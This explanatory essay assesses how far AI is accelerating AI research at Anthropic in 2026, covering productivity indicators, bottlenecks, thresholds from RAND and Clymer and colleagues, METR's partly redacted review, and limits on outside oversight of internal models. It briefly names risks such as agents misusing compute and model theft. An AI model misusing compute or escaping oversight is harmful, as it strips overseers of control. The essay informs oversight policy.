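| Indicator | Reading in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% |
| Productivity with the best internal model, by employees' own estimates | About 12 times normal |
| Research that Claude leads | 26% |
| Pace of progress on well-specified tasks | About twice the earlier rate |

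A dependency map can reconcile them. An experiment needs code, but it also needs compute, an idea worth testing and someone to judge the result. These inputs can barely substitute for one another, so more code speeds up progress only until another input runs short.

Kwa applied this reasoning to Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and every project needs a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding would then only double the number of projects and the amount of code. For merged code to rise eightfold, researchers would have to do the other work at least four times as fast, or each project would have to use far more code. Extra code per project is the more modest explanation. One reader of Kwa's post described something similar at work, where faster coding let people test more product ideas but they found good ones about as often as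 before. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

The AI Futures Model's throughput formula implies that a twelvefold gain in coding raises the amount of experimental work only about 1.5 times. Employees could therefore be right about their own productivity even if the company speeds up far less. Their estimates could also be inaccurate, since METR drew the figure from informal polls and interviews.

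Judgement, meaning how well AI chooses experiments and recognises good results, is therefore the most informative node to watch next, and it has the fewest measurements. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic, but the company redacted the analysis behind that finding.

### Thresholds and triggers

An indicator leads to action only if someone has decided beforehand what to do when it reaches a given level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND in April 2026, suggests that government planners should revise any strategy that assumes HLMI is a long way off if AI either completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

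Neither trigger specifies how it should be measured, and the choice of measure can move the date by more than a year. If a two-week project is 80 hours of work and horizons double every four months, AI would reach that length at 50% success around the end of 2026, starting from 16 hours in March. At 80% success, starting from an hour and a half, it would take until early 2028. The research trigger has the same problem. If Anthropic's index kept rising in a straight line, it would pass 50% in February 2027. On an S-shaped curve through the same two readings, it would pass 50% in October 2026.

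Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, use a productivity threshold instead. They consider most of a company's research and engineering automated when losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. Managers can consider this comparison without counting lines of code or rating projects.

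The answer depends on how much half the staff could produce. If output is proportional to staff, losing half the staff halves output, so AI has to more than double productivity to cross the threshold. If quadrupling the staff only doubles output, as the AI Futures Model assumes for coders, half the staff would produce 71% of the old output, and a 1.4-fold gain from AI is enough. METR's figures for Anthropic imply a gain of roughly 1.7-fold if the pace of progress is a fair measure of productivity, so the company could be on either side of the threshold.

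A second threshold in the same proposal is AI that could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little compute and little human help. Clymer and colleagues offer no specific metric for it, and they describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". By the time AI reaches each one, they want companies to have safeguards such as tools to detect agents misusing compute and security strong enough to prevent model theft.

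Field and colleagues' interviewees were divided on whether to set "red lines", thresholds that demand a strong response. A forecasting researcher warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the underlying danger. An employee of a frontier company thought AI might cross a line set today without much happening, in which case a ban would only have blocked useful work. Five interviewees preferred rules that require companies to report what they know.

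Developers' safety policies also contain thresholds. Anthropic's policy has one for dramatic acceleration of AI research, which the company's 2026 reports discuss in terms of a doubling. Crossing it would not necessarily stop development. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version of the policy had dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

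### The threshold and the July 2026 models

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Date of the models under review |
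| August | Anthropic publicly reports that AI speeds up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August–September | Anthropic finishes training another internal model, codenamed Model 3 |
| September–October | It finishes training Model 4 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

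No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Even METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies, by a rough calculation, about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. A company that waits until it is sure will act late, so the policy should state how probable a crossing must be before the company treats the threshold as crossed. With a limit of 10%, for example, Anthropic would have had to treat its July models as above the threshold.

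Outsiders learned of the possible crossing 16 weeks after the date of the models, by which time Anthropic had trained two more. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose anchors MTAIR had used, wrote in November that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Clymer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare. No catastrophe followed, and a company can respond before it publishes anything, but governments cannot prepare for an event they learn about afterward.

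### Who can see the readings

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed material and describe in general terms what was missing. The evidence was open to interpretation, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

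Outsiders had already struggled to check the company's claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February risk report, explains that the company's argument relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that weren't public. In the May edition of that review, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people estimate their own gains from AI poorly.

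Evaluators without special access can test only public models. Kinniment and colleagues' update covers only these, so it can't show what a company's best internal system does. The gap between public and internal models may widen. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models internal if they can do AI research, and a fifth expected a public release.

RAND's review recommends that companies agree on a standard way to monitor how much of their research is done by AI. It warns that each company has a reason not to go first, because publishing the figures could help competitors or attract regulators. Clymer and colleagues want governments to test internal models continuously. When they wrote in 2025, the American and British AI institutes had no way to track internal models and ran tests only before a model's release. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to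 let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Cremer and Whittlestone had accepted the same risk, but their map was too general to help anyone build AI, while Anthropic's data might be specific enough to do so. McCandlish promised a further report in the following weeks on where the company stands in relation to its own policy.
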